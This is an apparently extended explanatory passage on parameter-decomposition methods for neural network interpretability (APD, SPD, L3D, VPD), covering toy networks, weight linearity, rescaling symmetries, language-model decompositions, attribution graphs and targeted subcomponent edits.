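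Causal importance doesn't always have a unique value. In the earlier network, three neurons each add 1 to a total, and the answer is "yes" if the total is at least 2. Suppose each neuron is one part and only the answer has to stay the same. SPD could give two neurons an importance of 1 and the third 0, or give all three an importance of 2/3, since the total would still never fall below 2. With p = 0.5, the penalty is 2 for the first solution and 2.45 for the second, which favors picking two neurons. With p = 2, the penalties are 2 and 1.33, which favors spreading the importance evenly. Bushnaq and colleagues report that values of p on both sides of 1 work in practice. The ambiguity disappears if the total itself has to stay the same, since all three neurons then need an importance of 1.

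Random masks also test only a tiny sample of possible combinations. In later work, Bushnaq and colleagues add adversarial masks, chosen to do as much damage as possible, and apply the method to a language model.

### Directions that explain small changes

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, April 2025) introduced a method called L3D, which looks at how a network responds to very small changes in its weights and never removes anything. It appeared between APD and SPD, and Bushnaq and Sharkey worked on all three.

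For each input, L3D uses the network's output on another random input as a reference. It computes the gradient of the difference between the two outputs with respect to every weight. This gradient shows which small weight changes would move the output towards the reference or away from it. L3D then learns a set of low-rank directions in parameter space such that a weighted sum of a few of them approximates the gradient for any pair of inputs. The loss is the length of the reconstruction error divided by the length of the gradient.

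Chrisman and colleagues tested it on four kinds of toy network:

- For the small superposition network, L3D found one direction per feature, with a reconstruction error of 19%. They attribute the error to interference between features.
- A network with ten inputs and five hidden dimensions had to output ten different mixtures of its inputs. L3D found one direction for each input, with an error of 6.4%, even though the directions shared weights. The mixing coefficients they read off from these directions correlated closely with the true ones (r² = 0.92).
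- In a similar network, 30 inputs came in six groups that were always active together. L3D had eight directions available, used one for each group and left two unused.
- A deeper network had to square each of five inputs. L3D found a direction for each input, but the error was 32%. Part of the reason is that they allowed it to use only 10% of its directions on average, which for five directions is half a direction per example.

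They also moved the weights along each direction. In the superposition network, this mainly changed the matching output, and a large enough move switched it off. In the squaring network, large moves also changed other outputs, though much less than the intended one. So directions found from small changes can sometimes predict the effect of large ones.

The directions L3D finds have no particular length and don't have to add up to the network's weights. L3D is also as likely to find a direction as its opposite. SPD's parts do have a definite size, so it makes sense to ask what happens when you remove one.

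### A network on which the two views disagree

SPD defines a circuit by the effect of removing it, and L3D by the effect of small changes. On the superposition network, both find one part per feature. But the effect of a small change doesn't always predict the effect of removal. Sharkey gave Filan the example of an attention head that focuses almost entirely on one position. Suppose that position has a score of 10 and the only other position has a score of 0. The head then gives the first position 99.995% of its attention. Lowering its score to 9 only reduces that share to 99.99%, but lowering it to 0 reduces the share to 50%.

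The following network makes the disagreement complete. It has two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and its output is

clip(wa) + vb,

where clip leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, turns larger numbers into 1 and turns negative numbers into 0. Let w = 3 and v = 0, and treat these as the only two weights. The network then outputs a and ignores b. Training could easily produce it if the task is to copy a, since weight decay would push v to zero.

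| When a = 1 and b = 1 | Weight w | Weight v |
|---|---|---|
| Current value | 3 | 0 |
| Effect of raising or lowering it by 0.1 | None | Output changes by 0.1 |
| Effect of setting it to zero | Output falls from 1 to 0 | None |

By the removal test, w is the whole circuit. Its causal importance is 1/3 when a = 1, because the output stays at 1 until w falls below 1. The weight v contributes nothing and belongs to no circuit. L3D, however, would not need to include w in any direction, because the gradient for w is zero on every input, whichever reference output L3D uses. The gradient for v is not zero when b = 1 and the reference output differs, so L3D would report a direction that includes v, for a computation that the network doesn't perform.

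The two errors have different causes. L3D misses w because the output is flat near w's current value but not all the way to zero. The reverse can't happen to a part that SPD classes as idle, because if the output stays constant from full strength to zero, it must also stay constant for the first small step. L3D finds v because a gradient measures how changing a weight would affect the output, even if the weight currently does nothing.

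Removal is the better test of what a trained network is doing now, since it would be strange to say that a weight of zero carries out part of the computation. Small changes are more relevant to what further training could easily alter, and Chrisman and colleagues suggest using their directions to fine-tune a model on selected behaviours. They also point out that predictions from small changes work surprisingly well in today's large models. They suspect this is because such models have more weights than they need, and warn that a different training method could make the predictions less reliable.

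Removing a circuit also requires knowing how far to move along its direction. In this network, w has to fall by 3 before it counts as removed. When several circuits share a weight, you can't tell from its value alone how much of it to remove with each circuit. APD and SPD determine these amounts by requiring all the parts to add up to the network's weights.

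## Whether a network's weights are the sum of its circuits

Any list of vectors can be made to add up to a network's weights by putting whatever is missing into one extra vector. In their work on a language model, Bushnaq and colleagues add such a leftover component to each matrix and train the other parts so that removing it makes as little difference as possible. Adding up to the weights is therefore a weak test by itself. APD and SPD rest on a stronger assumption, which researchers call weight linearity, that the parts add up and that each part is enough to carry out its own mechanism when the idle parts are removed. Olah and colleagues also assumed this in their early notes on superposition in weights, but later came to think it may often fail.

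### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer stores three features in two dimensions, as unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

v1 = (1, 0), v2 = (−0.5, 0.866), v3 = (−0.5, −0.866).

The next matrix is 5I, where I is the identity matrix, so it makes every vector five times as long. If strengthening each feature is a separate circuit, the obvious part for feature 1 is the rank-one matrix 5 v1 v1ᵀ, which maps v1 to 5v1. The parts for the other two features have the same form, but the three parts add up to 7.5I, not 5I.

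Reducing the strength of each part from 5 to 10/3 corrects the sum, but then each part produces only two-thirds of the output for its own feature, and the other two parts produce the rest. Given v1, the part for feature 1 produces 10/3 times v1. The other two parts also respond, because v2 and v3 each have a dot product of −0.5 with v1, and together they add the missing 5/3 times v1.

The problem grows with the number of features. If n features spread evenly over d dimensions, each part can have only d/n of its full strength. With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, that is a tenth. The network that doubles two features with a single weight has two features in one dimension, so each part can have only half its full strength.

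Olah and colleagues suggest that weights may combine like a maximum. This works well for the doubling network, where each circuit needs a weight of 2 and the network's weight is 2. It doesn't work for 5I, whose bottom-right entry is 5. The corresponding entries of the three full-strength parts are 0, 3.75 and 3.75, so their maximum is 3.75 and their sum is 7.5.

Features can overlap without causing the problem. With only two features, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the part for the first can read along (1, −0.75), which is orthogonal to the second, and the part for the second can read along (0, 1.25), which is orthogonal to the first. The two parts then add up to 5I, and each multiplies its own feature by 5. With three features in two dimensions, the part for the third has no such direction to read along, because only the zero vector is orthogonal to both v1 and v2.

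In the online discussion of SPD, a reader pointed out to Bushnaq and colleagues that their toy network with 100 functions reads its inputs from a space of 1,000 dimensions. Its input matrix therefore doesn't test the difficult case.

### Is 5I one circuit or three?

The same reader objected more generally that superposition uses the same weights for several computations, so the components should add up to more than the weights. One of SPD's authors replied that if a network applies one linear map to everything, the right decomposition is the whole map.

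For 5I, this reply is convincing. Since v3 = −v1 − v2, any matrix that multiplies v1 and v2 by 5 must also multiply v3 by 5. No change to the weights can stop the network from strengthening feature 3 while it still strengthens the other two. The three separate circuits exist only in our description of the features. The APD team at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, considered it an advantage that their method should return such a map as one component, however many components it can use.

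The reply leaves open when a matrix inside a nonlinear network counts as one map. Suppose we replace 5I with three ReLU neurons, each of which reads one feature and writes it back with strength 5. Given v1, the first neuron writes 5v1 and the other two stay off because their inputs are −0.5. This network gives the same output as 5I for each feature alone, but it has three separable parts, which add up to its weights and are each sufficient for their own feature. The two networks differ only when features occur together. Given v1 + v2, the matrix returns 5(v1 + v2) and the neurons return half of that. So the features and their individual outputs don't determine how many circuits a network has.

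The reader was also dissatisfied that SPD had not split up the output matrix of the 100-function network, since that matrix has to recover 100 results from 50 neurons. The SPD author answered that reading out each circuit's result separately adds a lot of noise, so applying one global map is often the best a network can do. The author admitted overlooking this in the original packing construction.

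If that is right, a circuit's own share of the input matrix isn't sufficient for its mechanism, which also needs an output map shared with every other circuit. Weight linearity can still hold, but only if "sufficient" means sufficient together with the shared parts. The network's weights would then be the sum of its circuits and the shared parts.

### What the known constructions show

The SPD author also replied that in the known constructions of circuits in superposition, the circuits' weights do add up to the network's weights. The author had been unable to devise a general scheme in which they don't. The earlier network with six circuits on four neurons is a simple example of weights that add up, since every weight belongs to exactly one circuit.

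This shows that superposition is compatible with weight linearity, but it is weaker evidence about trained networks, because researchers built these constructions by adding circuits together. The APD team suggested that requiring the parts to sum to the network's weights isn't a real restriction, since a network can't have more independent mechanisms than weights. But that limit only makes such a sum possible, and doesn't show that a trained network's mechanisms add up to its weights.

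Even in the constructions, the parts are only approximately independent. If 400 idle circuits each add or subtract 0.01 from an output at random, their combined effect is typically about 0.2, which a network can tolerate if its signal is 1. But removing only the 200 or so circuits that subtract would raise the output by about 2. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a test requiring idle parts to be removable in any combination would therefore reject a decomposition they consider valid. In training, they apply each choice of removals to many inputs at once, which makes it hard to exploit noise that differs from input to input. They concede that the idle circuits are slightly involved, and call a description without them mostly faithful.

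ReLU neurons are a more serious obstacle. If circuit A sends 1 to a neuron and circuit B sends −1, the neuron outputs 1 when only A is active and 0 when both are. A's effect then depends on B, even though their weights are summed. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that training discourages such interactions between unrelated circuits. A network that stores the Eiffel Tower's location and also does modular arithmetic with months would make mistakes if one interfered with the other.

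One study roughly measured how strongly pairs of rank-one pieces interact through the same neurons in a language model. In the first layer, most pairs hardly interacted, but a few pieces interacted with almost all the others. The researchers suspect that if many pieces interacted, it would not be possible for many of them to be removable. If so, a method that searches for removable pieces may favour pieces that interact weakly, and the measurement isn't independent evidence that strong interactions are rare in the network itself.

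### Rescaling and relabelling

Many parameter vectors compute the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) reviews the changes to parameters that don't change a network's function, including relabelling and rescaling neurons. A good definition of a circuit should not depend on which of these equivalent parameter vectors a network has.

Relabelling the neurons is harmless as long as the circuits' weights move with them. But because neurons can be relabelled, a direction in parameter space identifies a circuit only within one network. In the |x| network, for example, the path that computes ReLU(x) is (1, 0, 1, 0), and swapping the neurons changes it to (0, 1, 0, 1).

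Rescaling shows the difference between the definitions more clearly. The table compares the |x| network with a version in which neuron 1 has ten times the input weight and a tenth of the output weight.

| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | (1, −1, 1, 1) | (10, −1, 0.1, 1) |
| Path through neuron 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (10, 0, 0.1, 0) |
| Output at x = 3 without this path | 0 | 0 |
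| Rank of the path in each matrix | 1 | 1 |
| APD's attribution to the path at x = 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Cosine similarity of the path and the network | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| APD's simplicity loss for the path (p = 0.5) | 2 | 3.48 |
| Gradient of the output at x = 3 | (3, 0, 3, 0) | (0.3, 0, 30, 0) |

Defining a circuit by removal gives the same result for the original network and the rescaled one. Rescaling multiplies each weight by a fixed factor, so parts that add up to the original network still add up to the new one after rescaling, and every combination of parts computes the same function as before. The rank of each part also stays the same, as do APD's attributions, because the gradient for each weight shrinks in proportion as the weight grows.

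Rescaling does affect definitions that use lengths or angles. Braun and colleagues' "in between" criterion relies partly on cosine similarity, which rescaling can raise from 0.71 to almost 1 without changing what the path does. APD's simplicity loss also changes, because it uses the sizes of singular values as a substitute for rank.

Gradients cause a different problem. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) notes that L3D, the method of Chrisman and colleagues, reconstructs gradients for individual examples instead of the weights. In the original network, the gradient at x = 3 points in the same direction as the path through neuron 1. In the rescaled network, the two are nearly perpendicular (cosine similarity 0.02). L3D would still identify neuron 1 in both networks, but in the rescaled one the direction it found would not be the circuit's own weights.

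Training may reduce this problem in practice. If the product of a neuron's input and output weights is fixed, the sum of their squares is smallest when the two weights are equal in size, so weight decay favours the original network over the rescaled one. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) proves a related result for hidden activations. Function-preserving changes add, duplicate or scale features in these activations, and under certain conditions, choosing the network with the smallest norm leaves only one possible geometry. A definition based on lengths could therefore be reasonable for a network with balanced weights.

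Duplicate neurons are a reason to describe circuits as parameter directions rather than subgraphs of neurons. Suppose the |x| network has two copies of neuron 1, each with half the original output weight. The graph of neurons gains a node, but the number of parameter pieces stays the same, because one rank-one piece of the input matrix can write to both copies and one piece of the output matrix can read from both.

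### Same function, different circuits

Requiring two networks to have the same circuits whenever they compute the same function would be too strict. A network can copy a two-dimensional vector with four ReLU neurons, one for the positive and one for the negative side of each axis. A second network can do the same with the axes turned by 45 degrees. The two networks agree on every input, but neither relabelling nor rescaling the neurons turns one into the other. Given (1, 0), the first network activates one neuron and the second activates two. Choosing the network with the smaller weight norm doesn't settle which circuits to prefer, because both norms are the same.

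*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) discusses a proposal by Barbiero and colleagues to treat any such difference between explanations as the interpreter's choice rather than a fact about the model. This is right for rescaling, which changes only the units of a neuron's output, but wrong for two networks that reach the same answer by different steps, such as the two multipliers, because a circuit is supposed to describe those steps. The paper warns that insisting on symmetries people find convenient could hide structure that matters to the model.

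The same network can also yield different decompositions. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed their language model twice from different random starting points and matched each rank-one piece with its closest counterpart in the other run. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the reading directions and 0.48 for the writing directions, up from about 0.13 for each before training. For whole pieces, it was 0.28, up from 0.01. They think there may be a whole space of equally good decompositions. Transcoders trained in the usual way on single layers agreed much better, at 0.81, but Bushnaq and colleagues consider agreement less important than faithfulness to the network's mechanisms.

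### Does rank one decide the answer in advance?

Bushnaq and colleagues chose rank-one pieces for SPD partly to save memory, but the choice also affects what the method can find. For example, SPD has to divide 5I into at least two pieces. These could read and write along the two axes, or along the same axes turned by any angle. All these choices are equally good, so only the sum of the two pieces gives information about the network.

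Grouping pieces that are active together can undo this division, but SPD groups them only after testing whether they can be removed. It therefore requires two idle pieces of one mechanism to be removable separately, even though they only need to be removable together.

A rank-one piece can also be too large, containing several circuits instead of one. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a construction called ping-pong superposition, which runs 64 rank-one circuits in layers only 21 neurons wide. Groups of eight circuits share neurons so that the sum of each group is still a rank-one matrix. SPD's training loss does not favor separating them, because the penalty for one piece that serves all eight circuits is no higher than the penalty for eight pieces that are active at different times.

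The language model showed signs of this, as some pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a penalty that rises slightly faster than the number of times a piece is needed. In a batch of 1,024 positions, a piece with an importance of 1 at 512 of them has a penalty of 4.50. Two pieces that each have that importance at 256 positions have a combined penalty of 4.00, so splitting the piece lowers the total penalty. But the penalty can't split the single weight in the doubling network, because if the part for positive inputs has the full weight of 2, nothing is left for the part for negative inputs.

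Choosing rank one therefore fixes the units from which the method builds circuits, but not the size of the final circuits. The penalty and the grouping rule then determine much of how those units are combined. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no principled, general measure of how simple a part is.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes a component as a rank-one matrix, with a reading direction and a writing direction, plus a rule for when the component matters. By this description, the doubling network could have two mechanisms that use the same weight under different rules. But the rule comes from a separate network that researchers train, so such a mechanism is more than a direction in the original network's parameter space. Adding the two mechanisms would also count the shared weight twice.

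### Computation without separable parts

Braun and colleagues say it is unclear how to divide networks into mechanisms "if such mechanisms exist". Bushnaq and colleagues similarly note that one first has to accept that networks larger than toy models have mechanisms.

For example, a network with no such parts could take a number x between 1 and 5 and compute (w1x + w2)², where both weights are 1. As a subgraph, it has two edges that lead into one node, and removing either edge changes the output for every input. At x = 3, the whole network outputs 16, the edge with w1 alone gives 9, and the edge with w2 alone gives 1. The remaining 6 appears only when both edges are present.

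No parameter direction is a part that the network uses for some range of inputs and not for the rest. Every input has an idle direction, along which the weights can move without changing the output, but no direction is idle for two different inputs. At x = 3, the idle direction is (1, −3), because the effect of increasing w1 cancels the effect of decreasing w2. At x = 4, it is (1, −4).

For any given input, a network with far more weights than outputs has many directions in which its weights can change without affecting the output. Dividing the network into circuits requires a manageable set of directions that each have no effect on the output for most inputs. If no such set exists, the only circuit is the whole network. Treating the whole network as one circuit adequately describes a network with two weights, but it doesn't help explain a network with a billion.

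This possibility is more plausible for some computations than for others. The argument about the Eiffel Tower and the months explains why training might keep unrelated knowledge apart, but it doesn't apply to computations used on almost every input, such as keeping track of grammar. The pieces that interact with almost all the others in Bushnaq and colleagues' model may belong to such computations.

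There may also be no sharp line between separable and inseparable parts. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, the effectiveness of connections varied over about ten orders of magnitude, with no gap between those that mattered and those that didn't. Helpful connections outnumber the model's weights, even counting only the most effective and helpful ones, so they can't all be independent parts.

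Bushnaq and colleagues suggest replacing the nearly yes-or-no measure of whether a part matters with a continuous scale. A few parts would give a rough account of how the network handles an input, and more parts would give a more accurate one. The number of circuits in use would then depend on how much error a researcher accepts.

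## Parameter directions found in a language model

Language models, unlike toy networks, have no known correct decomposition to compare results with, and the first attempts to decompose transformers covered very little of what a real model does.

In 2025, *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* applied SPD to two transformers. One was a toy model with two attention layers of one head each. Its input sequences contained a special marker twice, and at the second marker it had to predict the token that had followed the first. The standard solution takes two steps. First, the token after the first marker attends to that marker, which gives it information about the preceding token. Then the second marker attends to this token and copies it. SPD found a single subcomponent in five of the six matrices. In the sixth, which carries the copied token's identity, it found 11, probably because one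 direction can't cleanly distinguish 128 possible tokens.

The other model was GPT-2 small, decomposed on two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. The two sentences used 96 subcomponents. In the first MLP layer, two of these responded only to Bryant's name and one only to "Woods". Suppressing the directions for either athlete in the original model made it much less likely to name that athlete's sport, with little effect on the other athlete. The model still named Tiger Woods as the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit had broken the link from athlete to sport but not the link from sport to athlete.

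In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all the weight matrices of a language model except those that turn tokens into vectors and back. They had trained the model on the Pile, a large collection of text and code. The model has four layers with six attention heads each, and 67 million weights, about 28 million of them in the 24 matrices they decomposed.

### Removing unused parts in any combination

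Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents, causal importances and random masks, and adds masks optimised to do as much damage as possible.

If one part adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, as in the earlier pruning example, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it. VPD requires the output to stay the same for every combination of removals, so it has to class both parts as important.

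Random masks would expose this pair, since they would change the score by about 1.7 on average. But with thousands of subcomponents, the harmful combinations can be too rare for random sampling to find. VPD searches for them by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the masks to increase the error. During training, it adjusts the masks three times for every update to the subcomponents.

Bushnaq and colleagues want this stricter condition so that they can combine explanations. If one set of subcomponents accounts for the model's output on one input and a second set accounts for its output on another, the two sets together should account for both outputs. That fails if subcomponents from the second set interfere with the output on the first input.

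A separate transformer predicts the causal importances. It reads activations from throughout the language model, including those at later positions in the text. Its published dimensions imply roughly 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model has. The subcomponents are a compact description of the model's weights, but nobody has interpreted the transformer that predicts when each one matters. Researchers can at least test its predictions by removing subcomponents.

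### How much of the model the subcomponents reproduce

The team made 38,912 subcomponents available, and the finished decomposition used 9,972 of them. For comparison, splitting the 24 matrices exactly can take up to 18,432 rank-one pieces. The number of subcomponents used per layer ranged from 848 in the second layer to 3,709 in the first. The average token position used 205.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested how well these parts reproduce the model by running different selections of them and measuring the loss on new text. They also reported what percentage of its original training compute the model had used when it reached the same loss.

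| What runs | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the leftover component | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Subcomponents with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each subcomponent at a strength equal to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
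| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A loss of 2.71 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 6.7%, and a loss of 2.94 means 5.3%. Language models improve slowly late in training, so this small difference represents most of the model's training. With only the subcomponents that VPD marks as important, the model predicts text about as well as it did after 12% of its training.

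The only comparable figure the team found was 10%, from an experiment that replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features. VPD's figure of 8 to 27% is for almost the whole network, which is harder, but that network is far smaller than GPT-4. The measure also depends on how efficiently each model was trained.

### How much damage an adversary can do

The adversarial test gives much worse results. The team measured the damage as a KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical.

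| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A uniform guess over the model's 50,277 tokens would score at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the search makes the model far worse than guessing by weakening only subcomponents that were supposed to be unnecessary.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every attack, since an adversary can exploit the noise from idle circuits. They suggest asking which removals researchers might want to make, and on which inputs. For example, someone who deletes a model's knowledge of biology is unlikely to accidentally choose a combination of removals that exploits that noise when the model processes a sentence about football.

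That is a reasonable standard for editing, but noise probably doesn't explain the whole collapse. The search in this test had to use the same masks for all 128 passages in a batch, which makes such noise hard to exploit. The team expects that better training could make decompositions substantially more robust, but says it is unclear whether this one is robust enough for researchers to combine explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole model.

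### Comparison with transcoders

The main alternative is a transcoder, a learned replacement for an MLP layer. It takes the layer's input, activates a few of its many features, and adds up their output directions to approximate the layer's output.

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once, first with transcoders and then with VPD's subcomponents. VPD increased the loss less for a given number of active parts, whether they counted parts per matrix, parts per MLP layer or the total number of weights in the active parts. But they had trained VPD to reproduce the model's final output, and the transcoders only to reproduce each layer's activations.

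VPD lost its overall lead in a fairer comparison, in which the transcoders were also trained on the final output. The best single-layer transcoders raised the loss by 0.18 when each one received the original model's activations, as it had in training, while VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42. But the same kind of transcoder raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5 when each one received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. VPD's results hardly changed between these conditions.

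The team concludes that the transcoders had learned to compensate for particular errors instead of reproducing what each MLP layer does. That is plausible, but VPD was trained with many kinds of partial replacement, while each transcoder was trained with only one. Transcoders trained with a mixture might also have been more stable.

VPD seems less prone than transcoders to splitting one part into many when it has room for more. When the number of available subcomponents increased eightfold, the number in use stayed almost the same, at 6,500 to 7,000 by a slightly different count. Transcoders used nearly all their available features at both sizes tested.

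The team also looked for parts in a small decomposition that had several close matches in one eight times larger. They found several matches for 57% of single-layer transcoder features but only 2.7% of VPD subcomponents. This second result is weaker evidence, because a match required a cosine similarity above 0.5. VPD's output directions have an average similarity of only 0.48 even between two runs of the same size, so many subcomponents may have had no match.

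### Attention spread over several heads

Transcoders replace MLP layers, but VPD can also decompose attention matrices, just as it does any others. An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at each position it can attend to. Their dot product gives an attention score, which determines how much information the head takes from that position. A layer's query matrix contains the query weights for all the layer's heads, so one subcomponent of the matrix can contribute to the queries of several heads.

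Suppose a query subcomponent writes (2, 0) to one head and (1, 0) to another, and a key subcomponent writes (3, 0) to both. When both subcomponents are active at strength 1, they add 6 to the attention score in the first head and 3 in the second. A head's full score is the sum of the contributions from every pair of query and key subcomponents, so researchers can see which pairs make a head attend to a particular word.

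Bushnaq and colleagues focused on the second layer, where VPD found 15 query and 48 key subcomponents in use. One head in that layer gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and researchers using earlier methods would label it a "previous token head". But several other heads also attend to recent tokens, and a single pair of subcomponents, both in use on more than 96% of tokens, accounts for much of this behaviour. Removing the pair's query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query subcomponent made no noticeable difference.

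The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent for punctuation, line breaks and some common connecting words. This pair directs attention to the boundaries between phrases, at different distances in different heads. So one behaviour involves several heads, which also take part in other behaviours. A graph of heads could include every head that attends to the previous token, but it couldn't separate that behaviour from everything else those heads do.

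Attention heads still matter in this account. Those that attend to the previous token seem to read somewhat different information from it, although the evidence for this is weak. Some behaviours are also fairly concentrated in particular heads. One query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and attends back to "it" or "there". Most of its weight is in one head, with a smaller share in another. It sometimes picks out an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence, which suggests that the model has learned a fairly crude rule.

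One objection from outside the team is that VPD favours parts that matter on few tokens, but the circuits people most need to find, such as any that support deception, might be in use much of the time. One author replied that the method can find such parts, as shown by the previous-token pair, which is in almost constant use. But the author conceded that VPD would have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token.

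### A graph with parameter directions as its nodes

A list of 10,000 subcomponents doesn't explain how the model reaches an answer. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore linked them into attribution graphs, in which each node is a subcomponent at one position in the text. The strength of an edge is

sensitivity of the target to the source × activation of the source × causal importance of the source.

The sensitivity is a gradient that measures only direct effects, excluding those that pass through other subcomponents. The edge has strength 2 if the sensitivity is 0.5, the source's activation is 4, and the source's causal importance is 1.

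In Olah's definition of a circuit, the nodes are directions in activation space, and a rank-one piece of a matrix can be an edge between two of them. Here the rank-one pieces, which are directions in parameter space, are the nodes of a new subgraph, so researchers again have to decide which subgraph is the right one.

In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", for example, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The team looked for the subcomponents behind this prediction both with and without adversarial masks.

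| | Found without an adversary | Found with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the graph | 6 | 150 |
| Probability of "her" with masks equal to the importances | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Probability with random masks | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Probability with adversarial masks | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six nodes form two paths. One starts at "princess", where two MLP subcomponents in the first layer detect that the word is female. Two attention subcomponents in the last layer carry this information to "lost", where it raises the score of "her". Removing the second attention subcomponent from the whole model changes the top prediction to "his". The other path starts at "lost", where two MLP subcomponents in the third layer respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

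This explanation leaves out most of the computation, although the six nodes also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". The nodes can raise the score of "her", but they don't suppress other parts of the model that raise the scores of different words. When adversarial masks reactivate those parts, the model no longer predicts "her".

For "The prince lost his crown", the larger graph has 160 nodes and shares 95 with the one for "princess". The smaller graph again has six. When the team ran those six nodes on the sentence about the princess, the nodes predicted "his", which suggests that the model defaults to the male pronoun.

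The team found the same problem when the model had to close an angle bracket in "< u , v >". Removing the second layer's attention output at "v" lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. In a 158-node graph, the same removal left the probability near 1 when the masks equalled the importances, but lowered it to 0.021 when the masks were adversarial. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that most published methods for finding subgraphs with masks are likely to underestimate how many parts a network uses, because they don't include an adversary.

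Their larger graphs aren't fully faithful to the model either. The 150 nodes give "her" a probability of 1.000 when the model gives 0.586, because the pruning rewarded a high probability for "her" rather than agreement with the model. The team has also explained only the strongest paths. You can't calculate the model's output from an attribution graph alone, since an edge records how strongly one node influenced another on a particular input but not the function that connects them.

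These graphs also capture mechanisms that span several layers, which Braun and colleagues had intended single vectors to do. VPD can group subcomponents from different matrices into such vectors, and one group for left angle brackets spans two attention layers. But the team rarely used these groups, because individual subcomponents were already fairly easy to interpret. In the princess and bracket examples, the explanation across layers is mostly a graph.

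### Editing one subcomponent

If a subcomponent performs a particular function, changing it should change that function and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in one MLP matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not to the same character elsewhere. They kept one subcomponent's reading direction and replaced its writing direction with the one that makes the model predict "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

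For comparison, they used a common technique called LoRA to train a small low-rank change to the same matrix. With 10 training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the manual edit on nearby words but more on text in general. With 947 examples, it had fewer side effects on both.

Goodfire, where several of the authors work, describes the edit as "precise and predictable" in its summary for general readers. The paper is more cautious and says that the team chose this task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to it. However, LoRA, which performed better, also relied on the decomposition, because its training examples came from places where the chosen subcomponent mattered.

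### Decomposing only what a task uses

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute. Decomposing it only on the inputs of interest takes less, and the 2025 study did this with two sentences about athletes. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) point out a problem with this approach in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. If every activation in the chosen sentences lies along (1, 0), a subcomponent that reads (1, 0) and one that reads (1, 5) behave identically on them. Removing the second would also affect any input with an activation along (0, 1), but nothing in the chosen sentences gives a reason to prefer the first.

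Their solution, presented at a workshop of the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, is to train on the chosen inputs and ordinary text together. Each matrix has a catch-all component for everything that isn't needed on the chosen inputs. The catch-all stays fully active on ordinary text, but on the chosen inputs an adversary can remove any amount of it, so the subcomponents have to produce the right output without relying on it. The penalty on causal importance applies to both kinds of text, which discourages subcomponents from interfering where they aren't needed.

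Vigouroux and Sharkey tested this on the model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed. Their inputs were two lines of Python that load popular libraries under short names, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Decomposing both lines together gave 77 subcomponents. Of these, 69 closely matched subcomponents found by decomposing the lines separately, including 32 that both lines seemed to use. Two runs from different random starting points also agreed well.

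They then decomposed the model on CSS, a language for styling web pages. This took about 7% of the computing power of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. With only these running, the model's predictions were fairly close to the original's on CSS (a KL divergence of about 0.6) but much worse on every other language (2 or more). On English text, the reduced model mostly predicted "the".

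These 1,638 subcomponents are enough to predict CSS, but many are also active on other text, so deleting all of them would damage more than the model's knowledge of CSS. A few are much more specific. One responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing such subcomponents made the model's predictions worse on CSS but didn't change its predictions on other languages.

In a larger model, with 12 layers and 85 million weights outside its token matrices, the method found 248 subcomponents for the two lines of Python. Deleting the subcomponents specific to one line removed the model's ability to complete that line, with almost no effect on other text. When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the model on the two lines alone, without ordinary text, deleting any of the resulting subcomponents had large side effects.

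They also swapped the writing directions of the subcomponents specific to "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". The edited model completed the first with "pd" and the second with "np", and its other predictions hardly changed. Training had not rewarded subcomponents for working after such a swap, so this is good evidence that the subcomponents carry the associations. However, they tried the swap on only two pairs, and short memorised phrases are easier to edit than most knowledge.

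Vigouroux and Sharkey also warn that networks sometimes have several mechanisms for the same task, a case that neither their method nor VPD fully handles. As in the earlier example with three neurons, the penalty on importance can favour keeping only as many parts as the answer needs. The targeted method may then leave the spare parts in the catch-all, so someone who deleted the listed subcomponents to remove a capability could find that the model still had it.
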